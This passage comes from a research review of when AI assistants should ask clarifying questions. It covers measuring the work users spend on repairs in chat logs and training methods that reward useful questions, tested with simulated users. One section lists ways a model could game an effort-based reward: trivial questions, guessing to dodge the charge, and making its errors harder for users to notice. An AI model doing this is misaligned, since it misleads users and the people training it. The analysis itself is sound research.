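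Whether the time saved is worth the risk depends on how common faults are and how much harm they do. Suppose one answer in ten breaks a requirement, and people accept such answers 13 percentage points more often after questions. They will then accept one extra faulty answer for every 77 answers they review. Reviewing each of those 77 answers about 26 seconds faster, the average difference across the study, saves 33 minutes in total. Before counting the time to answer the questions, checking less is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a fault sets the user back less than 33 minutes more than catching it would. The limit rises to 54 minutes if we instead use the 8-point difference in how often people named the fault, though that difference was not significant.

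Returning the wrong earbuds might take about as much time as the user saved by checking less, but having to pay an extra month's rent as a deposit could far outweigh that saving. The experiment can't show how carefully people would check a real lease, because nobody had to live with the choice. Faults were also unusually common in the experiment, and people who rarely see one may check even less.

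These results don't give assistants much reason to avoid useful questions. In the first worked example, asking cut the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to 5%. Even if users accepted wrong answers a third more often afterwards, as the rise from 39% to 52% would suggest, they would still accept fewer of them overall. The danger comes from faults that the question doesn't prevent, such as a bracket arriving late when the assistant asked only who would install the lock.

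The assistant could catch many of these faults itself. In the smart lock example, it had both the one-week deadline and the two-week delivery time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants apply extra checks to the parts they have asked about, where users are likely to check less. If the assistant checks its draft against the user's requirements before sending it, the user can safely spend less time doing so.

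## Measuring in transcripts who bears the cost

The ask-or-guess rule depends on how often a guess is right and how long users take to fix a wrong one. A developer can estimate both from real conversations, and an outsider with access to logs can use the same estimates to check whether an assistant is shifting work onto its users. But simply counting questions and corrections, the obvious approach, can be misleading.

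### A procedure

1. Choose conversations at random within each kind of task, such as editing, coding or health questions. Include those that ended after one reply, and join up chats in which the same user tried the same request again.
2. Label each grounding act and note who performed it. Have two people label the same sample and check their agreement with Cohen's kappa.
3. Link every user repair to its trouble source, the turn in which the misunderstanding began.
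4. Decide whether the assistant could have prevented the repair by asking a question or by making better use of what it already had.
5. Record how the repair ended.
6. Count the words the user read and typed and the messages they sent, and convert these into time.
7. Estimate what the user would have spent with a different assistant that led to an equally good result.

The labels that Shaikh and colleagues used for WildChat are a good starting point for the second step. A language model can do most of the labelling, but researchers need to test it on conversations they didn't use to write its instructions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* compares a model's labels with the researchers' own on ten conversations for each thing they wanted to measure. At first 56% of the labels matched, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until all of them did. Because they fitted the instructions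 to those conversations, the perfect match is weak evidence that the model labelled the other 250,000 correctly.

Raters agree more when a judgment is broken into smaller ones. Potts and Sudhof had two models judge whether each of 10,000 WildChat conversations had failed and whether the user had shown it. The models' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62 when they worked from the transcripts and 0.84 when they worked from a short report of signals in each conversation, such as the user expressing frustration. Some of that rise may be artificial, because any error in the shared report would have misled both models.

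Almost any repair looks preventable in hindsight. To limit this bias, raters can read the conversation only up to the assistant's reply, write their own reply, and then see what the user typed next. They should judge what the assistant could have done, regardless of who caused the trouble, because the blame is often shared. In 42% of the conversations with friction in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, the user left something out and the model then misread the request.

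Recording how a repair ended matters because people often start repairs that nobody finishes. In *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, Goddard and Gillespie's coders marked each request for clarification in 585 discussions and recorded whether the original speaker, someone else, or nobody answered it. Their categories add up to 355 requests (the text gives 335), of which 66, or 19%, went unanswered. A model trained on this coding flagged 26,249 requests in the full set of 3,750 discussions, and 45% of them got no reply. One would expect this figure to be lower than the 19%, since some requests get a reply that doesn't answer them. The model may have flagged many ordinary questions, or the hand-coded discussions may have been unusual.

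An assistant nearly always replies, so silence is a poor test of whether a repair worked. A user's repair needs one of three codes: fixed, if the next reply acts on it; failed, if the reply repeats the mistake or makes a new one; and open, if the user leaves or changes the subject before anyone can tell. A clarifying question from the assistant is also open if the user never answers it. The user may have decided that answering was not worth the effort, but the question would still count in the assistant's favor in a simple tally.

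### Three measures

user's share of grounding acts = user's grounding acts / all grounding acts

preventable repair rate = preventable user repairs / assistant replies

excess user cost = user's observed cost − user's cost under the alternative, for an equally good result

The preventable repair rate is the number of preventable repairs divided by the number of replies, because dividing by the total number of repairs would give 100% to an assistant whose users made only one repair in 1,000 replies, if that repair was preventable.

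A rough formula for the user's cost in seconds is

*C* = 0.24 × words read + 1.5 × words typed + 5 × messages sent

This assumes that the user reads 250 words a minute, types 40, and spends five seconds sending each message and waiting for the reply. It leaves out thinking and checking, which a transcript doesn't record.

### The shop owner's chat, measured

A slightly longer version of the shop owner's chat has six turns.

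| Turn | What happens | Words | Grounding acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner asks which was the best month | 5 | None |
| 2 | The assistant names December, by revenue, and adds four paragraphs on seasonal demand | 250 | None |
| 3 | The owner says they meant profit | 5 | Repair |
| 4 | The assistant apologizes, confirms that the owner meant profit, and names March | 50 | Acknowledgment |
| 5 | The owner says they meant profit from sales, and that March includes a $9,000 insurance payout | 10 | Repair |
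| 6 | The assistant says it understands, names October and offers to make a chart | 20 | Acknowledgment, follow-up question |

The owner performed two of the five grounding acts, or 40%. The assistant could have prevented the repair in turn 3, because the table had columns for both revenue and profit. It could not have prevented the one in turn 5, because the table contained nothing about a payout, though a rater might disagree if March had stood far above every other month. One preventable repair in three replies is a rate of 33%. The owner read 320 words, typed 20 and sent three messages, which comes to 122 seconds.

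Suppose the assistant had asked "By revenue or by profit?", or had replied "December by revenue, March by profit." Either way, it keeps its later replies to five words, and the owner still has to mention the payout before getting to October.

| | What happened | Assistant asks | Assistant gives both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the owner reads | 320 | 15 | 11 |
| Words the owner types | 20 | 16 | 15 |
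| Messages the owner sends | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| User's cost | 122 s | 43 s | 35 s |
| User's share of grounding acts | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Preventable repair rate | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Excess user cost of what happened, against this alternative | | 79 s | 87 s |

The owner's share of the grounding acts rises as the owner's work falls. The assistant that did worst gets credit for an apology, an "I understand" and an offer of a chart, while the one that gave both months performed no grounding acts. The preventable repair rate is a better measure, but it can't distinguish between the two alternatives, and an assistant could bring it close to zero by asking ten questions before every answer. Only excess user cost includes the time that questions take and compares the total with the total for something else the assistant could have done. The definition of cost shifting includes that comparison, so the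 other two measures can only suggest where to look for it.

One chat can't show whether the assistant should ask every user to clarify, so a fair measure of a policy is the average excess over all similar requests, including those where the assistant guessed right.

### Finding the misunderstandings

People disagree about where misunderstandings occur, which limits how well anyone can count them. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) had three students mark friction in 200 chats in which people helped each other with Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. They defined friction as a disruption caused by the two people having different beliefs about what they had established. Agreement between pairs of students, measured by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, was between 44 and 66 for finding the same friction, and only 14 to 26 for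 marking the same turns.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 51 and 22 against the students' labels, which is within the range of the students' agreement with each other, so the difficulty of the task partly explains its low scores. But it marked 495 stretches of friction, while the students marked 266, and it tended to miss friction that came late in a chat or that nobody had openly asked to clear up.

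GPT-4o was better at judging outcomes. Its ratings of whether a chat had solved the problem correlated at 0.78 with the students' ratings, so it may help check whether two results are equally good. Friction was a weak sign of failure, appearing in 53% of the chats that solved the problem and 64% of those that made no progress.

A simple rule can find some repairs without a model. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health for prompts that repeated an earlier one. Their program drops common words and scores two prompts by the largest of three numbers:

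- how closely they match as strings of characters
- the words they share, divided by all the different words in both
- 0.85 × the words they share, divided by the words in the shorter prompt

A score of 0.72 or more counts as a repeat, and prompts that share fewer than two words score zero. "Which was our best month?" reduces to "best" and "month". If the owner then types "Which was our best month by profit?", the score is 0.85, so it counts as a repeat. "No, I meant by profit" shares neither word and scores zero. "Which was our best month for online sales?" also scores 0.85, although it is a new question. The rule is useful for finding reworded requests but misses direct corrections like the owner's.

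Some misunderstandings leave no sign in the transcript. For example, a manager tells an engineer to learn Torch, meaning an old program, and the engineer agrees but studies its modern successor, PyTorch. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) planted hidden disagreements like this in synthetic conversations between colleagues. When they asked nine models to list the disagreements, the best F1 score was 34%. The models did better at writing multiple-choice questions for the simulated colleagues to answer separately, so that different answers would reveal a disagreement. GPT-5.4 did best, at 49.5%.

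In 18 real meetings, a small model trained to write such questions found an average of 2.9 disagreements that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. Researchers could similarly ask an assistant's users after a chat what they had meant, then compare their answers with what the assistant had assumed. This requires access to the users, so it won't work on old logs.

### Counts that mislead

Raters and models easily mistake follow-up questions for clarification requests. The Reddit forum with the highest share of turns flagged as clarification requests (34%) was one where users interview celebrities and other guests, so many of those turns were probably ordinary interview questions. In the shop owner's chat, not counting the offer of a chart as a grounding act would raise the owner's share of these acts from 40% to 50%. Excess user cost avoids this problem because a question takes the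 same time to read however it is labeled.

Some tasks need more discussion with any assistant. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and Wang and colleagues found that the odds of a repeated prompt were about twice as high when users wanted complex financial research. Suppose two equally good assistants each cause preventable repairs in 5% of replies on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. If hard tasks account for 20% of one assistant's replies and 60% of the other's, their overall rates will be 8% and 14%. Comparing them within each kind of task removes this difference, as long as the categories are narrow enough.

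An assistant looks better when users quit early. If the owner had closed the chat after turn 2, believing December was the answer, they would have spent 73 seconds instead of 122 and made no repairs. Such cases may be especially common with software. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked with a chatbot, either by text or through a person who spoke its words. People started fewer repairs when they knew the words came from a machine. This weakens the idea that users correct an assistant more freely than they correct a person.

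Survival analysis can keep users who quit in the data. Goddard and Gillespie used it to estimate how many turns pass before someone on Reddit asks for clarification, allowing for discussions that end before anyone asks. It could also estimate how long users take to get a good result from an assistant, counting those who quit as unfinished instead of dropping them. But the standard method assumes that users who quit would otherwise have done about as well as those who stayed, and people often quit because a chat is going badly. It is safer to report how many users got a good result alongside how long they took.

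Dropping short conversations causes a different problem. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) measures users' effort by the number and length of their replies after the opening request, and counts only conversations in which the user replied at least once. If an assistant got every easy request right immediately, only its hard requests would count, and its users' average effort could look higher than that of an assistant that got the easy ones wrong.

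Leaving out the opening request also hides the work of users who try to prevent misunderstandings. An owner who has had to correct the assistant before might start with 60 words that rule out every misreading they can think of, and the assistant might reply "October". The transcript would contain no repairs, but the owner would have spent 95 seconds, more than twice as long as with the assistant that asked a question. Counting the words in the opening request accounts for the typing but not for the effort of imagining what might go wrong.

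Reading is the largest and least certain part of the estimate. The 240 words that the assistant added to its first answer account for 58 of the 79 excess seconds, so an owner who skipped them would have lost only a little over 20 seconds. Word counts are a poor guide to time even in a controlled setting. In the basket-matching experiment, Zeng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.51 between the length of a round in words and in seconds, and they attribute the difference partly to reading time and interface delays. The gaps between messages in a log are no more reliable, because the user may have stepped away.

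Counting every word as effort by its writer would be worse. The owner typed 20 of the chat's 340 words, so the assistant would appear to have done 94% of the work, although most of its words only gave the owner more to read.

### What requires an experiment

Logs are enough to find the kinds of request that most often lead to preventable repairs, or to track whether an update changes that rate. Measuring excess user cost requires an experiment, because a log shows each conversation with only one assistant. A developer can randomly assign users to an assistant that asks about ambiguous requests or to one that answers immediately, and keep everything else the same. The excess is the difference in average cost between the two groups, counting all users, including those whose requests were clear. Random assignment also controls for differences in tasks, since both groups will bring similar work.

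The experiment has to time the whole session. In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), a very small study, people tried an ordinary chatbot and a system that asked questions first. With the questions, the average number of messages correcting or redirecting the model fell from 2.75 to zero, but the average total time was 46.5 minutes, compared with 44.0 for the ordinary chatbot. Someone who counted only those messages would have concluded that the questions saved people a lot of work. The study can't rule out that they saved some, because the times varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 24 minutes. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a five-minute difference between two separate groups with that much variation takes about 300 people in each.

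A shorter session is an improvement only if the result is no worse. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered an assistant's questions reviewed its answers faster but accepted more of the faulty ones. The developer should therefore set a standard for the result in advance, and raters should check each result against it without knowing which assistant the user had.

A single session will also miss the long prompts that people learn to write. An experiment could detect these by following new users for several weeks. If repairs become rarer in the group whose assistant never asks clarifying questions, while the users' opening messages get longer, those users are probably doing the same work earlier.

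### Whether some users pay more

An average can hide large differences between users, even when their transcripts are identical. Someone who reads English at half the assumed speed would have spent 199 seconds on the shop owner's chat. That is 152 seconds more than with the assistant that asks, compared with 79 seconds more at the assumed speed.

No study appears to have measured excess cost separately for second-language speakers or beginners, but there is evidence about parts of it. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 models and rated the prompts from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary and spelling. A one-point improvement in one of these qualities was associated with a first answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points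 higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

Zhou and colleagues argue that people who get worse first answers need more turns and time to fix them, but they didn't measure this. Their results may also overstate the effect of language. For the lowest level of content, they told the translating model to make the ideas vague or off-topic, and a vague request is likely to get a worse answer even from a fluent writer.

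Second-language speakers also do work that never appears in a transcript. In *See what I'm saying?* (2020), a study of voice assistants, they spent considerable time finding the right words and managing their pronunciation. Typing removes only the pronunciation problem. Some of the learners in *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (2024) found it easier to describe a programming problem in their own language but got better answers from ChatGPT in English. Newer models may have narrowed that gap in quality.

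An assistant can also reduce this work. *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026) describes a small study of a chatbot for migrant care workers. Four participants, more than half the group, said they could communicate well with it in limited English, often using short or ungrammatical messages. The chatbot seems to have made writing easier for these users, but one participant had trouble with some of the English words in its replies.

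For beginners, much of the extra work probably comes from what the other party assumes they already know. Sarkar and colleagues found that friction in the Ubuntu chats often came from differences in expertise. In one chat, a helper told someone to use a basic command and learned only five turns later that the person didn't know how to type it. But a beginner who can't tell that an assistant's answer is wrong will accept it and leave without discovering the problem. Unless researchers check the results for each group separately, the users whom the assistant serves worst could therefore appear to do the least work.

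## Training assistants to take on more of the work

Developers who can measure how much work users do can also try to train assistants to reduce it. Models learned to use short names when training rewarded the ones that worked. Teaching a model to ask good questions is harder, because a question's benefit appears only after the user answers, and training usually compares single responses from the assistant without including what follows.

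### Judging a reply by what happens next

A question about football may refer to soccer or the American game. A rater who sees only the model's first reply will tend to prefer whichever answer fits their own interpretation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) have the rater answer the model's clarifying question and read its next reply before judging. They call these judgments double-turn preferences.

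A test of the idea used real Google queries for which human annotators had recorded the possible answers. The raters were simulated users, one for each recorded answer, and each user's goal was to get that answer.

1. A model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to each question.
3. A model uses that reply to give a final answer.
4. The opening that gets the most users to their expected answer wins. A tie goes to the direct answer.
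5. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

The scores below measure how well the answers matched all the expected ones, from 0 to 100.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, by imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
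| Choose whether to ask, ranked by outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking the same candidate questions by outcome, rather than with a reward model that judges single replies, raised the score by 4 to 6 points. This is good evidence that judging one reply at a time makes it hard to tell useful questions from useless ones.

The comparison between asking and answering is less convincing. Always asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3, although there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated user had seen the expected answer, and removing replies that contained it word for word wouldn't have removed every hint. Someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't have given those hints.

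The models that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question did so about 56% to 61% of the time. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% from asking at random at the same rate. It was somewhat better at recognizing clear questions that it could answer correctly.

The tie-break is also the only thing that accounts for the user's effort. If four of five users mean soccer, a question that satisfies all five is preferred to an answer that satisfies four, even though those four didn't need the question. Under the ask-or-guess rule, however, the question is worthwhile only if fixing a wrong guess takes more than five times as long as answering the question.

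### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this approach to longer tasks and included a charge for length. For each possible reply, their method simulates up to two further exchanges with a user, does this three times, and averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

score = task result + interactivity − min(*λ* × tokens, 1)

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and *λ* sets the penalty for each one. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Training then favors the replies with the highest average score.

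In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. The untrained model's code also converts everything to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't request. A reward for immediate helpfulness gives that reply a higher score than one that asks about the details. When the reward is calculated after two or three simulated exchanges, the question scores much higher because it leads to code that works.

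Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 conversations for each of three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The table compares their final version with the original model and with the original model told to ask questions.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's similarity to the target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
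| Math problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per math conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Interactivity on documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% relative to the prompted model, with absolute gains of 2 to 4 points. The jump in interactivity is less meaningful than it seems, because training rewarded high scores on a similar rating, and the judge's top mark requires an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

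Another weakness is that the length penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens for code and math, and the average math conversation was longer than that even after training. Beyond that length, the model could give the user more to read without a larger penalty.

In a test on short reading questions, training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but it also raised the share of clear ones from 10% to 28%. If one question in five is ambiguous, the trained model would make about 73 more useful clarification requests and 145 more needless ones per 1,000 questions. The simulated user may partly explain the needless requests. It was instructed to be vague early on to save effort, so during training it was usually worth asking about an opening request.

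Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three versions. Those using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the original, and 15.6% less than those using the prompted version. Conversations averaged 28 minutes including breaks, so the 10.4% saving was about three minutes. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher, and people rated their documents slightly better.

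This study is some of the best evidence that training can reduce users' work, but everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so it couldn't show whether the trained model would let people finish in fewer. People also judged their own documents, and answering thoughtful questions may have made them feel better about the result. One person complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given, and one said the prompted version asked the same questions "over and over".

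### Contrasting a question with an answer

Another approach starts with conversations in which the correct choice between asking and answering is already known. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pairs the correct reply with an incorrect one that makes the opposite choice. If the correct reply to a request for airport data is a question, the incorrect reply is a database query that guesses what the user wanted.

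The method, ACT, updates these pairs during training. The model writes its own reply, and if it answers when it should have asked, or asks when it should have answered, that reply becomes the loser. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the winner if that answer is correct and the loser if it isn't. DPO then trains the model on the updated pair.

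Chen and colleagues started with Zephyr, a small model already trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, the datasets from the earlier experiment on DPO and questions. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables.

| Conversations used | Method | Choosing to ask or answer | Final answer | Final answer after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Imitation | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
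| 50 | ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| 250 | Imitation | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| 250 | ACT | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

With only 50 conversations, ACT made the model much better at choosing when to ask and at using the user's replies, but the model's final answers hardly improved overall. Without the simulated conversations, the model chose when to ask almost as well (81.4), but its score after a question fell to 50.1. The model therefore seems to learn when to ask from the contrast, and how to use the replies from the simulated conversations.

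ACT's advantage in choosing didn't extend to the short reading questions. ACT with 250 conversations scored 53.3 for its choices and imitation scored 53.5, although ACT's answers were closer to the expected ones.

Both methods also depend on someone having decided which action was right, and ACT allows only asking or answering. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for "the recorded investment for Americas", and the table lists one figure for leases and another for loans. They class a reply giving both figures as overhedging, which risks overloading the user. But reading that one sentence would probably take the user less effort than answering a question, just as giving both months would have been quickest for the shop owner. Training on this contrast does not reward a model for giving both figures.

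### Rewarding the information a question brings

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give each question its own reward. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model to estimate how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

reward for a question = 0.3 × [log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without it)]

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the reward for the question is 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero. The copy has to stay frozen so that the scoring doesn't change as the model learns.

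This reward helps only once the model has started asking questions, so Li and colleagues add a bonus of 0.3 when it asks about an ambiguous request. They subtract 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. The model also gets a score for its final answer. They train it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same request and favors the better ones.

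They trained Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, which has about 15,000 training questions, with GPT-4o playing the user. In the last row of the table, a much weaker model replaces GPT-4o.

| Training setup | Final answer | Final answer after a question | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87% | 26% |
| No reward for information | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76% | 17% |
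| No bonus or penalty for asking | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 68.3 | 65.7 | 9% | 4% |
| Full reward, weak simulated user | 67.7 | 53.6 | 46% | 13% |

Only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so at these rates the full method would ask about 140 useful questions and 218 needless ones in every 1,000 requests. That could still save users time. If each question takes 10 seconds to answer, the useful ones have to save an average of 26 seconds each to make up for the time spent answering them all, which is plausible when a wrong answer takes two minutes to fix. The same method asked needless questions much less often with Gemma 2 9B, requesting clarification for 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

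With the weak Qwen2.5 3B as the simulated user, the full reward worked slightly less well than a reward without its two special terms. Li and colleagues checked eight of the simulated user's replies and found that only one matched what the user was supposed to mean. In one case, the user wanted the change from the first quarter to the second, but when the assistant asked which period, the simulated user said "Fiscal Year 2019". A good question followed by a wrong reply gets little or no reward, so training did less to reinforce asking questions. A 7B model gave suitable replies in all eight cases, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

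Each result comes from one training run, and the method may be sensitive to chance or to its settings. With a bonus of 0.1, the final score was 70.2, lower than with no bonus, and with 0.5 it was 70.3.

Rewarding information can also encourage the assistant to make the user do the task. For the shop owner, few questions would bring more information than "Which month had the highest profit?" Li and colleagues prevent this by forbidding their simulated user to give any figures from the table, but a real owner might look up the answer.

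### Learning with a limited number of questions

Real users will answer only a limited number of questions, so an assistant should ask the important ones first. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to do this with requests for pictures. They took a detailed description of a photograph, hid up to 15 details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

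One kind of simulated user answered everything. An impatient kind could stop at any point, with

probability of answering at most *b* questions = (*b* / *B*)^1.5

where *B* is the most the assistant may ask. With a limit of ten, this user has a 35% chance of answering five or fewer.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO-style updates on 290 requests. With a patient user and one question allowed per hidden detail, the model recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. When it could ask no questions, the two figures differed by only one point (14% and 15%), so nearly all of the improvement came from the conversation. Training with impatient users brought no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users, where that version recovered 66% of the details and the version trained with patient users recovered 69%.

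When the trained models could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions, generally fewer than there were hidden details, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to use their full allowance. The likely reason is that during training they always asked their full number of questions unless the user stopped first, so the reward trained them in what to ask but not in when to stop.

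Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the model trained with patient users on 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a person saw a picture, wrote a request for it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 s | 440 s |
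| Gain in the picture's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better pictures in less time, though they read and typed more. Counting questions would overstate the savings, while counting words would suggest that the training had made things worse. Some of the time saved was probably waiting rather than effort, because the trained model generated about half as many tokens, mostly by doing less hidden reasoning. At 100 tokens a second, shorter waits would account for about 29 of the 94 seconds saved.

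The assistant in this study kept asking questions until the person stopped it, so the experiment couldn't show how people would fare if the assistant decided when to stop. The target picture also stayed on the screen, which made the questions easier to answer than they would be for someone with only a rough idea of what they want.

### Charging for the user's effort

None of these methods directly penalizes the assistant for the time a question takes. *When to Ask, When to Answer* does, in shopping dialogues where the assistant has to work out which item a customer means. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and each question subtracts 0.1, so giving a wrong answer instead of a correct one lowers the score as much as asking 20 questions. If one question would settle which item the customer means, the assistant should ask it unless it is at least 95% sure of its guess.

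| Method | Average reward | Stopped after the right number of questions, when two were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.584 | 0% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5 7B | 0.486 | 5% |
| Imitate an ideal questioner | 0.938 | 89% |
| Then train with GRPO | 0.926 | 70% |
| Then train with ArCHer | 0.918 | 65% |
| Then train with BACE | 0.940 | 85% |

The untrained model did worse than a model that never asked questions. It asked on 52% of the requests that needed no question and failed to ask on 74% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as offering to add the item to the cart. Imitation training fixed nearly all of these problems. Training with GRPO and ArCHer, which also learns to estimate how useful each message will be, then made the model more likely to stop early when it needed to ask two questions.

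BACE leaves the model's writing unchanged and trains only a small component that chooses between the model's proposed question and its proposed answer. The component learned to ask whenever more than one item remained possible. That rule suits this task, where the assistant receives a list of the possible items and the list for a clear request contains only one. A real assistant would first have to notice that there was another possibility.

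*Sharing the Cost of Success* (2024) gives two artificial players, a guide and a follower, one shared score for a similar game. The hope is that once they have learned to succeed, they will reduce their combined effort to score higher. With a human user, training changes only the assistant, so the developer has to estimate the user's effort. One possible reward is

*R* = *Q* − *c* × *T*

where *Q* is the quality of the result from 0 to 1, *T* is the user's time in seconds, and *c* is the charge per second. At *c* = 0.002, a perfect result is worth 500 seconds. Using the earlier time estimates for the shop owner's chat, the assistant that guessed wrong and needed corrections would score 0.76, the one that asked 0.91, and the one that gave both months 0.93. The order is right, but a model could exploit this reward in several ways.

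- **Trivial questions.** Suppose the developer adds CIGAsk's bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. "Do you mean last year?" takes the owner about 8 seconds and costs the assistant 0.016. It collects the bonus without learning anything useful.
- **Needless questions.** "Which month had the highest profit?" costs about the same if *T* counts only reading, typing and sending. It leaves out the minute the owner spends searching the table, and a simulated user who already knows the answer doesn't have to search.
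- **Guessing to avoid the charge.** If an 8-second question raises the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points, it is worth asking only while *c* is below about 0.019. A developer who sets the charge higher will teach the assistant to guess.

How quality is measured also matters. If *Q* is the owner's own rating, the assistant scores 0.85 when the owner leaves satisfied after 73 seconds, wrongly believing that December was the best month, but only 0.76 when the owner notices the mistake and gets it fixed. The assistant could raise its score by making its errors harder to spot, so someone other than the user has to check the result, at least in training.

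A fixed penalty each time the assistant asks also has a loophole, because the assistant can put five questions in one message. The shopping task prevents this by letting the assistant ask about only one attribute at a time. In an ordinary chat, a penalty based on the user's time would discourage these long messages, if the estimate included the time spent thinking of answers.

### How far simulated users resemble people

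All six methods trained with simulated users, and only two of the studies also tested the results on people.

| Method | What the simulated user knew | People in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Double-turn preferences (Zhang and colleagues) | The expected answer | None |
| CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues) | The finished document or full problem | 201 |
| ACT (Chen and colleagues) | A summary of the goal | None |
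| CIGAsk (Li and colleagues) | The question the user meant | None |
| Limited questions (Pranav M R and colleagues) | A full description of the picture | 76 |
| BACE (*When to Ask, When to Answer*) | The right item | None |

These simulated users all have a definite goal, and most answer whenever the assistant asks a question. This makes questions look more useful and less annoying than they would be with people. Simulated users can also catch wrong answers that people would accept, as in the REVOIR tests, so guessing looks safer than it is.

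*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did, and assistants succeeded more often with them. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), found that an assistant's success rate on online shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, a larger difference than many gains from training. Its simulated users were also the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English, so an assistant trained with them may learn least about the people it already misunderstands.

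*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging about simulated users. It used 909 conversations between people and models on math tutoring or document writing. Ratings from simulated users with profiles of a person's background and writing style had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. That may be good enough for comparing finished assistants. Training is a harder test because it pushes the assistant toward whatever the simulated user rewards, including things people wouldn't reward.

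The picture study shows that training an assistant with unrealistic simulated users can still help real users. The simulated users were much more patient than people. With a limit of 15 questions, a simulated user had only a 9% chance of answering three or fewer, but people did so in at least half of the rounds. People also stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had said enough, while the simulated users' patience didn't depend on how good the questions were.

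*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) was the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user in training affects an assistant's work with people. It notes that researchers who train assistants with simulated users still mostly rely on language models playing the user, which tend to be predictable and to write in a more orderly way than people do.

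### What a successful training run would have to show

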